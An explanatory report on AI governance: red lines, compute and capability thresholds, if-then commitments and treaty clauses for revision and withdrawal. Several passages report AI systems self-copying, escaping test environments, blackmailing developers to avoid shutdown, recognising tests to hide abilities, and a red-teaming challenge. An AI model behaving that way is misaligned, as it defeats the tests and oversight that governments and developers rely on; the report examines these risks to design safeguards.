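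In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 experts who signed the resulting statement, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

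- be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

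The scientists also wanted governments to register large models and training runs, and to open their markets only to countries whose rules met a global standard. They presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

The second proposal, CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), began at the UN General Assembly that September. It asked governments to agree internationally on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 Nobel Prize or Turing Award winners.

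The campaign lists possible red lines but doesn't endorse any of them, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made the call easier to sign but left governments with no draft to accept or reject. One of its precedents shows the risk of loose wording. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but many of them still use facial recognition to monitor the public.

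### The end-2026 deadline

The organisers of the Global Call hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the Indian summit in February 2026 and agree on clearer ones at the UN's Geneva dialogue in July. They also hoped that, by the end of the year, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start negotiating a treaty.

Governments have kept to little of this timetable. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* reports a workshop in Delhi during the summit, but no endorsement by states. In Geneva, António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). But he used the term to mean protecting human dignity and keeping people in charge of decisions in courts, hospitals and policing, and he discussed frontier systems under a separate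 heading. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists recurring themes including gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, but not red lines.

In late September, the organisers were still asking governments to open negotiations, in the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The signatories want governments to limit RSI until it is safe, and to replace companies' self-imposed limits with a common threshold that outsiders verify.

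The text of the Paris Declaration that the Government of the Netherlands published in November contains no list of prohibitions. Two weeks later Guterres urged states to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His deadline falls almost 11 months after the campaign's. By early December governments had not agreed on red lines and were not negotiating a treaty, so they will almost certainly miss the campaign's deadline.

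The campaign has had some effect. Its organisers have met diplomats from more than 20 countries, and they report that the same six subjects came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This is limited evidence of agreement, because the organisers ran the workshops themselves and naming a subject is much easier than saying where the limit should be.

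### Testing one red line

The Beijing line on self-copying shows how hard these rules can be to word. It forbids systems that are "able to copy or improve" themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance".

The rule is vague. Cloud companies run software that starts extra copies of a model whenever demand rises. If an engineer approved that software a year ago, it is unclear whether today's copies have explicit approval. It is even harder to tell what counts as "improve", since AI already writes much of the code for new AI systems. The statement also applies the rule to creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities", but gives no way to compare abilities.

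How much useful work a ban would prevent depends mostly on the word "able". Copying files and starting programs are basic skills for an agent that writes software, so a strict ban on the ability would rule out many useful agents. A ban only on copying without permission would prevent very little useful work. At a meeting of the OECD's expert group in November 2024, one member warned that red lines could restrict useful applications and suggested studying how to ban harmful practices without doing so.

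*Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) shows that checking for the ability is also difficult. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed the self-copying line, with Meta's model making a working copy of itself in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that neither had crossed it. Results like these depend on the tools and instructions that testers give a model, and the Beijing statement specifies neither.

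A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems:

*Developers must prevent their AI systems from starting copies of themselves, or of comparable models, on any computer that a named employee has not approved for this purpose.*

Automatic copying inside an approved data centre would remain legal. An inspector could compare the list of approved computers with records of where the model has run. But the narrower rule can't bind strangers who download a published model, and an inspector might discover a breach only after the copies had spread. Tests of the ability would still be useful as a warning, even if failing one didn't break the rule.

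A red line should also specify what happens when someone crosses it. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, described AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid shutdown, as "AI that is too powerful". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* that both had already happened in some form, including OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July. Türk's description doesn't specify whether a developer should then delete the model, retrain it or repair the test environment.

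### Requiring a process

A rule can require developers to look for harms that nobody has imagined yet, even though no red line can forbid those harms in advance. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Britain then began to require every offshore operator to produce a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough. The operator has to work out what could go wrong on its own platform, including dangers that the regulator never listed.

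A safety case is only as good as the search for hazards behind it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. AI developers could likewise assume that a model is safe because it hasn't yet caused a disaster.

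IDAIS would require developers to show convincingly that their models won't cross the red lines, using tests, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". Nobody can yet guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, so a strict version of this duty would stop frontier development. A milder version would require developers to present their best evidence to an outside body that could demand more, so the standard of proof could rise as safety research improves.

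Process duties work better than the other three techniques for harms nobody has imagined yet, but they are expensive. A university that trains a small model can't produce hundreds of pages of evidence, and it usually has no reason to. Negotiators therefore need a way to decide which developers the duties apply to.

### Three kinds of threshold

A threshold is a cutoff on a continuous scale. The OECD's blog post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* compares setting one to deciding how many hot days make a heatwave. For AI, negotiators can set the cutoff at an amount of training compute, a capability or a level of risk.

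Compute is the easiest to measure. Engineers can estimate it before training starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Predicting each token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six.

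For a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This is 12 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and slightly above the 10^26 in California's law on frontier AI. If the developer used 16 trillion tokens instead, the total would fall to 9.6 × 10^25, and the Californian law would not cover the model unless later training raised the total above 10^26. The danger does not change suddenly at either threshold. Members of the OECD's expert group thought that thresholds work best where risk rises substantially above a particular value, and nobody has found such a value for compute.

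A capability threshold is closer to what governments care about, such as whether a model can help an amateur make a weapon, but it is harder to word. Anthropic's original threshold for chemical and biological weapons applied to a model that could "significantly help" certain groups to create and use them. According to Bello, the company acknowledged in April 2026 that its new model met this wording "under a very literal reading", but judged that the model didn't pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but a treaty would have to settle who makes that judgement.

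Official definitions can also make a rule too broad. An American executive order of September 2026 uses "super intelligence" for everything the law defines as artificial intelligence. Under that definition, a duty meant only for superintelligent systems would also cover spam filters.

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable combination of probability and severity. Aircraft regulators, for example, require designers to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Designers can estimate this because they have long records of how parts fail.

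An example with invented numbers shows what happens without such records. Suppose a government will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that terrorists cause an epidemic. It believes that ten groups try each year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success:

yearly risk without AI ≈ 10 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000

If an AI model made each group ten times more likely to succeed, the risk would reach the limit, so the government could set its capability threshold at a tenfold increase. But if each group's chance is really 1 in 10,000, ten times the first estimate, the risk has reached the limit before anyone uses AI, and no increase is acceptable. One participant in an OECD consultation said that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." So for unpredictable risks, a risk threshold can help governments explain their goals, but it can't reliably trigger a duty.

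### What a compute line misses

Compute is only a rough guide to danger, and a compute threshold misclassifies some models. Many models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only that fraction. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its initial training therefore took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the EU's threshold.

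Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated that this requirement halved about every eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years and about 6 × 10^24 in 32 months, which is below even the EU's threshold. Cleaner training data has a similar effect.

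Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when people use it. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^12 FLOP for the trillion-parameter model. If a user let the model reason through a million tokens instead of 10,000, it would do 100 times as much computing and might solve a problem it had failed to solve before, yet its training compute would be the same.

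A training-compute threshold for individual models also fails to account for what many agents can do together. A thousand copies of a model below the threshold could divide up a cyberattack, with some looking for flaws while others write the code to exploit them. The model's training compute is the same as when a single copy answers homework questions.

Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. A model that works only with genetic sequences may need far less compute than a general one and still be dangerous if misused. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, therefore set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data.

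Compute thresholds are still useful because a developer knows how much compute it will use before a model exists, and an outsider can check the figure without testing the model. They are therefore a reasonable way to decide who must register and run tests, though a poor guide to which models are safe.

### The OECD survey

Many experts take a similar view. In autumn 2024 the OECD and several research institutes invited 379 experts to answer questions about thresholds, and 166 took part. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked them to score 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

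| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for training compute | −0.53 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
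| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Two of the most popular qualities, verifiability and durability, are hard to combine. Outsiders can verify a compute threshold fairly easily, but it goes out of date as algorithms improve. A capability threshold lasts longer, because helping an amateur make a weapon will be dangerous however little compute it takes, but the tests needed to verify it are still immature. This helps to explain why the experts wanted several kinds of threshold, each for a different purpose.

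Respondents disagreed most about whether to define any thresholds by compute. Those from private companies slightly opposed using compute to select systems for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others supported it (0.79). Company respondents were also less supportive of a duty to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5, against 1.33). However, the company figures come from only about 25 people, and companies would bear the cost of both measures.

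Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a good tool, so their survey may overstate support for thresholds. The survey also records only experts' opinions about what a good threshold would be like, and nobody has yet shown that a threshold has prevented an AI disaster.

### A worked if-then commitment

An if-then commitment pairs a threshold with a specific precaution. It suits governments that disagree about whether a dangerous capability will appear, because they only have to agree on what to do if it does. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary should expect the commitment to require little beyond testing for the capability.

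Some companies already have such commitments. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quotes one from OpenAI's safety framework: if a model reaches a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The commitment has a trigger and a duty, but OpenAI runs the test and decides which safeguards are adequate.

A clause in an international agreement could be tighter. This one uses invented figures:

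*If a model at least doubles the rate at which untrained volunteers complete a set of laboratory tasks, compared with volunteers who have only a search engine, its developer must withhold the weights and block help with such tasks for everyone except approved researchers. A government AI institute must run the trial before release. The developer must act within 24 hours of the result and inform the other parties within 72 hours.*

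| Part | In this clause | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The volunteers' success rate doubles | A number leaves less room for argument than "significantly help" |
| Test | A trial with harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon | It measures what people can do with the model, not only what the model knows |
| Tester | A government institute | The developer would lose money if the model failed |
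| Duty | Withhold the weights and block certain help | Other uses of the model can continue |
| Deadline | Trial before release, restrictions in 24 hours, notice in 72 | Nobody can recall weights after publication |

Even this clause is flawed, because a small trial can show a large difference by chance. Suppose 5 of 50 volunteers succeed with the search engine and 10 of 50 succeed with the model. The success rate has doubled, but chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one trial in six. With 500 volunteers in each group and the same rates, chance would almost never do so. But a large trial takes time and money, and the developer will want to release its model.

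The clause therefore needs a default for unclear results. Letting the developer go ahead leaves the public with the risk that the small trial missed something, while applying the restrictions until a larger trial is finished delays the developer. For published weights, it is better to apply the restrictions, since an unnecessary delay would last a few months but publication cannot be undone. For a model that customers can reach only through the developer's own computers, a temporary release with monitoring might be enough, because the developer can still withdraw it.

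### Tests that models recognise

From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. AI models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use, and according to the safety report that Bello cites, this has become more common. Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to behave differently during tests, but a model might learn to do so without anyone intending it.

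This is a serious problem for if-then commitments, because a model that hides an ability never triggers the duty. The Beijing red line against deception addresses this directly, but it is partly circular, because a model that was very good at misleading regulators would also be good at passing the test for whether it misleads them.

Tests can also fail when models become too capable for them. The non-profit METR estimates how long an expert would need to do the software tasks that an AI model completes at least half the time. In May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours, and warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a treaty had set a threshold at 40 hours, its parties would have had no dependable way to tell whether a model had reached it.

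A clause can allow for this by treating positive and negative results differently. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the ability, be hiding it, or need better tools or instructions than the testers gave it. A positive result should therefore be enough to trigger the duty. Before accepting a negative result, the institute could ask for more evidence, such as the model's behaviour in ordinary use or an examination of its internal workings. Trials in which volunteers write their own questions have a small advantage here, because they resemble ordinary use more than a fixed exam does.

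### Convening states at a threshold

One possible duty for states is simply to meet, and the Call for Control from the President of the Republic of Finland suggests an institution that could convene them.

A rough trigger is good enough for calling a meeting, because a false alarm only brings officials together for two days. The trigger could be a jump in METR's measurement, a serious incident, or a warning from two governments' AI institutes. A trigger that stops a company from releasing a model needs a careful test, since a false alarm may cost the company a great deal of money. States that can't agree on a threshold for restricting models might therefore still agree on one for discussing them.

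Bello argues that states can't act together on a threshold that they haven't defined together and don't know a model has crossed. A government may not even know that a model exists if its developer uses it only internally. The convening duty would therefore work only if developers also had to report internal models that reach the threshold.

The meeting itself is the other weak point. If delegates arrive with no agreed options, they may spend it arguing about whether the test was fair. The founding text could require the institution to call the meeting automatically, without a vote that a developer's home government might block, and to give delegates a short list of prepared measures. These could include repeating the test jointly, tightening security for the model's weights, and temporarily delaying the model's release.

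## Providing for revision, expiry and withdrawal

A treaty on AI can become too weak or too strict while its wording stays the same. If better algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, then after 32 months a fixed cap on training compute will allow abilities that originally took 16 times as much compute. But if researchers learned to control much more capable models, the same cap would needlessly keep people from using them.

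Governments can include clauses in a treaty for changing or leaving it, but these can make its promises less reliable. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, compares such clauses to insurance policies. A state that can get out of a bad bargain is more willing to join and to accept demanding terms. If leaving is too easy, states will leave whenever compliance is inconvenient, and their partners, expecting this, will put less effort into complying. If leaving is too hard, states may refuse to join, or may break the treaty when it becomes more burdensome.

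### What existing agreements contain

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined 234 randomly chosen agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, she reports that 96% contain some kind of flexibility. Most have an end date, including more than 80% of those on economics and just over half of those on the environment. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016), she reports that 70% let states withdraw and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a state suspend a duty without leaving. Only 13 of the 234 have none of these three features.

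Koremenos argues that when states can't tell who will gain from an agreement, they tend to give it an end date, so that a state that does badly can renegotiate. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union argued with countries without nuclear weapons over how long the Non-Proliferation Treaty should last. They settled on 25 years, after which a conference would decide on an extension. In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent.

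She also finds that states attach conditions to flexibility, such as a notice period or proof of an emergency, to prevent abuse. However, her sample contains only agreements that entered into force, so it can't show how many negotiations failed because the terms were too rigid or too loose.

### Clauses for changing the rules

A framework convention lets states agree on aims before they agree on duties. Under the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, the parties could adopt protocols at later meetings. A state could join the convention and stay out of a protocol, which made the convention easy to join but did not guarantee that states would join the protocols.

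Technical annexes hold details that experts expect to change. The 1973 convention on trade in endangered species lists the protected animals and plants in appendices. Its parties can add a species to either of the two main lists by a two-thirds vote, and the change takes effect after 90 days, while the rules on permits stay as they are. A state can still exempt itself from a listing by entering a reservation.

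Some treaties treat silence as consent to an amendment. The 1960 convention on safety at sea required two-thirds of its parties to accept an amendment explicitly, and none of the amendments that governments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect. Under the 1974 version, a technical amendment takes effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant shipping, object. If it takes effect, a state that objected still isn't bound by it. This procedure would suit technical rules for AI, such as how to run a safety test, because a busy ministry could no longer delay a change by ignoring it.

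Review conferences require parties to discuss whether a treaty still works. The Biological Weapons Convention called for one after five years, which had to consider new scientific and technological developments. The parties have held nine, yet the treaty still has no inspections, because they are only required to discuss problems, not solve them. Governments can give a review more direction. When they tightened the ozone rules in London in 1990, they promised to review them in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule", according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990), and in 1992 they did accelerate it.

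### Clauses for suspending or ending duties

An expiry date forces the parties to decide whether to continue an agreement. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and allowed an extension of up to five years. The two governments used the full extension in 2021, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An end date can persuade cautious states to sign, but the limits may run out when the parties are too hostile to replace them.

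Escape clauses are common in trade agreements. From 1947 to 1994, Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade let a country restrict imports if "unforeseen developments" seriously injured its producers. The country was supposed to compensate its trading partners, which could retaliate if it didn't. According to Helfer, governments used the clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but compensation and retaliation became rare. Trade rules came to rely instead on requiring a government to prove that it met the conditions and letting other countries challenge its case.

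An AI agreement could include a similar clause for a country that needs to suspend information-sharing during a cyberattack. Letting a country escape a ban on training dangerous models would be riskier, because a government can lift a tariff after an emergency but may be unable to undo a loss of control over an AI system.

Withdrawal clauses vary widely. Huikuri (2023) notes that a member can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, whereas the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. The Paris Agreement on climate change barred withdrawal for three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a party until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election.

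If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal but its nature implies a right to leave, the default notice period is twelve months, according to *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016). If it implies no such right, a state may still try to leave by citing a "fundamental change of circumstances", but lawyers disagree about when this works, and the change must be one that the parties didn't foresee. Negotiators of an AI treaty already foresee most of the changes that might make a state want to leave, such as an outsider catching up, so an explicit withdrawal clause would be safer than relying on this rule.

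The advantage of long notice periods, according to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), is that states can still leave if circumstances change but have less opportunity to surprise their partners. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found that notice periods tend to be longer where states are tempted to cheat. Withdrawals are uncommon, but they do happen. Helfer counted 1,546 from treaties registered between 1945 and 2004, affecting only 191 of 5,416 treaties.

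### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

The Montreal Protocol has an unusually strong procedure for revision. Its parties can make an "adjustment", a change to the limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers, without asking each country to ratify it. The current text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, sets out the steps:

1. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs.
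2. The secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before they meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they can vote. The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other countries.
5. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

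Suppose 80 developing countries and 40 others vote, so that a proposal needs 80 votes for a two-thirds majority. If all 80 developing countries and 15 of the others support it, it gets 95 votes but still fails, because 15 is not a majority of 40. The double majority therefore stops either group from imposing a proposal on the other. The 1987 rule, also published by the Ozone Secretariat as *Article 2*, favoured big users of the chemicals, because the countries making up the two-thirds had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption.

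The parties have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped, since a government that blocked consensus could still be outvoted.

The first limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were modest, and the parties tightened them twice within five years. The last changes in this table come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992).

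| Limit on CFC use in industrialised countries, as a share of 1986 use | Under the 1987 text | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| In 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| In 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| In 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Developing countries had more time, and the Copenhagen text let the parties approve exceptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the latest being the thirtieth meeting, in 2018.

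The procedure made these changes quick, but other factors also gave governments reason to tighten the limits. Scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole, chemical companies had found substitutes, and the protocol combined trade measures with a fund for poorer countries.

An AI agreement could use adjustments to change a compute threshold or the details of a required test, but the waiting periods would have to be shorter. Six months before the meeting and six months after it add up to a year. At recent rates, the length of software tasks that AI can finish would grow by a factor of three to eight in that time.

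A double majority rule, which requires a majority in each of two groups of parties, could give the United States and China a veto each. This would happen if negotiators divided the parties into states with and without frontier developers and only those two countries were in the first group, since a majority of two is both. The vetoes might persuade them to join, but the other parties could then not outvote either of them on the limits that matter most.

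### Why amendments are slower

Adjustments can't add a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol. That takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

The London meeting of June 1990 produced both an adjustment and an amendment. The adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission, a US agency that compiles treaties. The amendment, which added more chemicals, entered into force on 10 August 1992, as the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) records. The adjustment took about eight months and applied to all parties, while the amendment took more than two years and applied only to the parties that had ratified it.

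The gap can last much longer. In October 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, chemicals that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. By 7 November 2025, 169 parties had ratified it, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025). The Ozone Secretariat counts 198 parties in all, so the amendment still didn't bind 29 of them nine years after its adoption.

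The same distinction would matter in an AI treaty. If the treaty covered only training compute, the parties could easily adjust the compute threshold but would need an amendment to cover dangers that arise after training, such as large groups of agents working together. A broader scope would avoid the need for an amendment, but governments would be agreeing in advance to limits they couldn't foresee. They might accept a treaty that names several subjects and lets the parties adjust the rules only within those subjects.

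### The climate convention's harder path

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 resembles the Vienna Convention in form, but its parties found it much harder to add binding commitments. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, set binding emissions limits for rich countries only and took more than seven years to enter into force. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. A 2012 amendment set new limits for 2013 to 2020, but it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

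One reason was that the climate convention's parties have never agreed on a voting rule for most of their decisions, so they need consensus, and a few determined governments can hold up the rest. The larger reason was economic, because almost every industry used fossil fuels, whereas a small number of companies made CFCs and could sell substitutes. Rich and poor countries also disagreed about who should cut emissions first. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country instead sets its own target.

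Frontier AI resembles both the ozone and climate cases. As with CFCs, governments have only a few producers to regulate. But AI is useful throughout the economy, and no safe substitute is ready for the most capable models. The United States and China also see AI as a source of power over each other, which was never true of CFCs. A framework convention on AI could easily stall as the climate convention did unless its founding text includes a voting rule.

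### Framework conventions for AI

The most detailed proposal comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a convention with three aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing global risks, and making legitimate decisions about AI's future. Separate protocols could cover subjects such as access to AI, military uses and concentrations of power. Governments would start with a protocol on public safety, which would sort AI systems into four tiers:

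- Systems with negligible global risk would need no common rules.
- Systems with manageable risk would need a licence based on common standards.
- Systems with tolerable but higher risk could exist only in a joint international laboratory.
- Nobody could build systems with unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards existed.

The protocol would also set up a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to monitor compliance and a body to settle disputes. Most systems would fall into the lower tiers if AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, but many would move into the upper tiers if AI advanced quickly and nobody knew how to control it. This move would not require a new treaty.

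Like other risk thresholds, the tiers depend on estimates that governments don't have. Where scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose that regulators use the most cautious estimates in a reasonable range. For loss of control, estimates vary so widely that the most cautious might put every frontier model in the top tier. States that trusted the lower estimates would probably refuse to sign. Sorting models by their capabilities and the safeguards around them would cause less disagreement.

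Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN on 26 September 2026 that governments should explore all options, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026) reported the speech under the headline *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, which is stronger than what Balakrishnan said, since he didn't offer a text or a timetable. He also suggested an institution to set common technical standards, and cited the UN's telecommunications and nuclear agencies as examples. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common legal framework for AI in his own speech.

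Balakrishnan thought it was too late to ask for a halt to AI development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He compared safeguards to the brakes on a fast car. His convention would therefore probably start with testing and limits on autonomous systems rather than a cap on development.

### The objection that two stages are too slow

The ozone agreements are the standard example of a successful framework convention, yet almost 30 months passed between the Vienna Convention and the signing of the Montreal Protocol. The climate negotiations took far longer. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would grow about 56-fold in 30 months.

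Cass-Beggs and colleagues reply that governments can negotiate the convention and its most urgent protocol at the same time, and that a core group can adopt the protocol first. The UN General Assembly set a precedent in November 2000, when it adopted a convention against organised crime together with protocols on human trafficking and migrant smuggling, less than two years after formal negotiations began. But governments already agreed that traffickers were criminals, and they have no comparable agreement about AI developers.

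Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, answers the objection differently. Ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, so governments had time for a first stage with no binding limits. AI development is fast and exponential, so Finke would put the limits in the first stage and decide later when to relax them. This removes the delay before the limits begin, but also the main attraction of a framework convention, which is that hesitant states can join before accepting burdensome commitments. Finke's approach would work only if the leading AI powers were already frightened enough to accept limits.

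### When to relax a limit

Finke considers a cap on the compute used to train a model, as in a draft treaty that other researchers have proposed. The parties would be China and the members of NATO. A "relaxation condition" is an event or finding that allows the parties to raise the cap. They could raise it in several steps, and a high enough cap would effectively end the agreement.

Finke looked at older treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified how the parties would know that the treaty had achieved its purpose. Their clauses on ending the agreement mostly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

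Finke judges relaxation conditions by four criteria, in descending order of importance:

- Accuracy: whether the condition is met only when the risk has really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
- Preservation of sovereignty: whether a state that changes its mind can still leave.
- Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

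The paper rates seven candidates:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition: the cap stays unless all parties agree | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
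| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a later body writes | Depends on the conditions | High | Depends on the conditions | Medium |

Some of Finke's ratings are generous. Finke admits that people may dispute whether an AI system or its user caused an incident, yet rates the incident condition as highly verifiable. A company or government could also stage incidents to keep the cap in place. A period without incidents under a cap is weak evidence about models that the cap has kept anyone from building.

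Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with shocks, is the only candidate with high accuracy, but it is difficult to define. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its cap after the first result would have acted too early.

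Finke therefore recommends leaving the definition for later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve them. If they couldn't agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

If the parties can't agree on an extension either, the agreement would presumably expire, so a state that wanted to end the cap would only have to stall. Companies that expected the agreement to expire could also stockpile chips for the day it ended, as Finke acknowledges. Negotiators could reverse the default, so that the cap continued for two years unless most parties voted to end it. More states might then refuse to sign, but those that signed would have a reason to negotiate in good faith.

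### Testing the four-month notice period

Finke would also let a state withdraw after "extraordinary events" if it gave four months' notice. Several arms-control treaties use that phrase, and the withdrawing state generally judges whether such events have occurred. North Korea relied on such a clause when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still don't accept that it has left.

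The four months come from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The parties then need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, while the fastest planned construction of a site of about a gigawatt, enough power for a large city, would take 12 months.

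Suppose the parties detect the construction after one month and give notice at once, and the outsider needs three months to train its model after the building is ready. Both figures are invented.

| Construction time | Outsider finishes its model | Parties are free after 4 months' notice | Parties are free after 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Month 7 | Month 5 | Month 13 |
| 12 months | Month 15 | Month 5 | Month 13 |

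If construction takes four months, the standard year's notice would bind the parties to the cap for six months after the outsider had finished building. If it takes 12 months, a year's notice would be just short enough. Finke's figure is therefore right for the fastest case but shorter than necessary for a gigawatt site. Governments that tracked chip sales might also learn of the outsider's plans before construction began, and could then accept a longer notice period.

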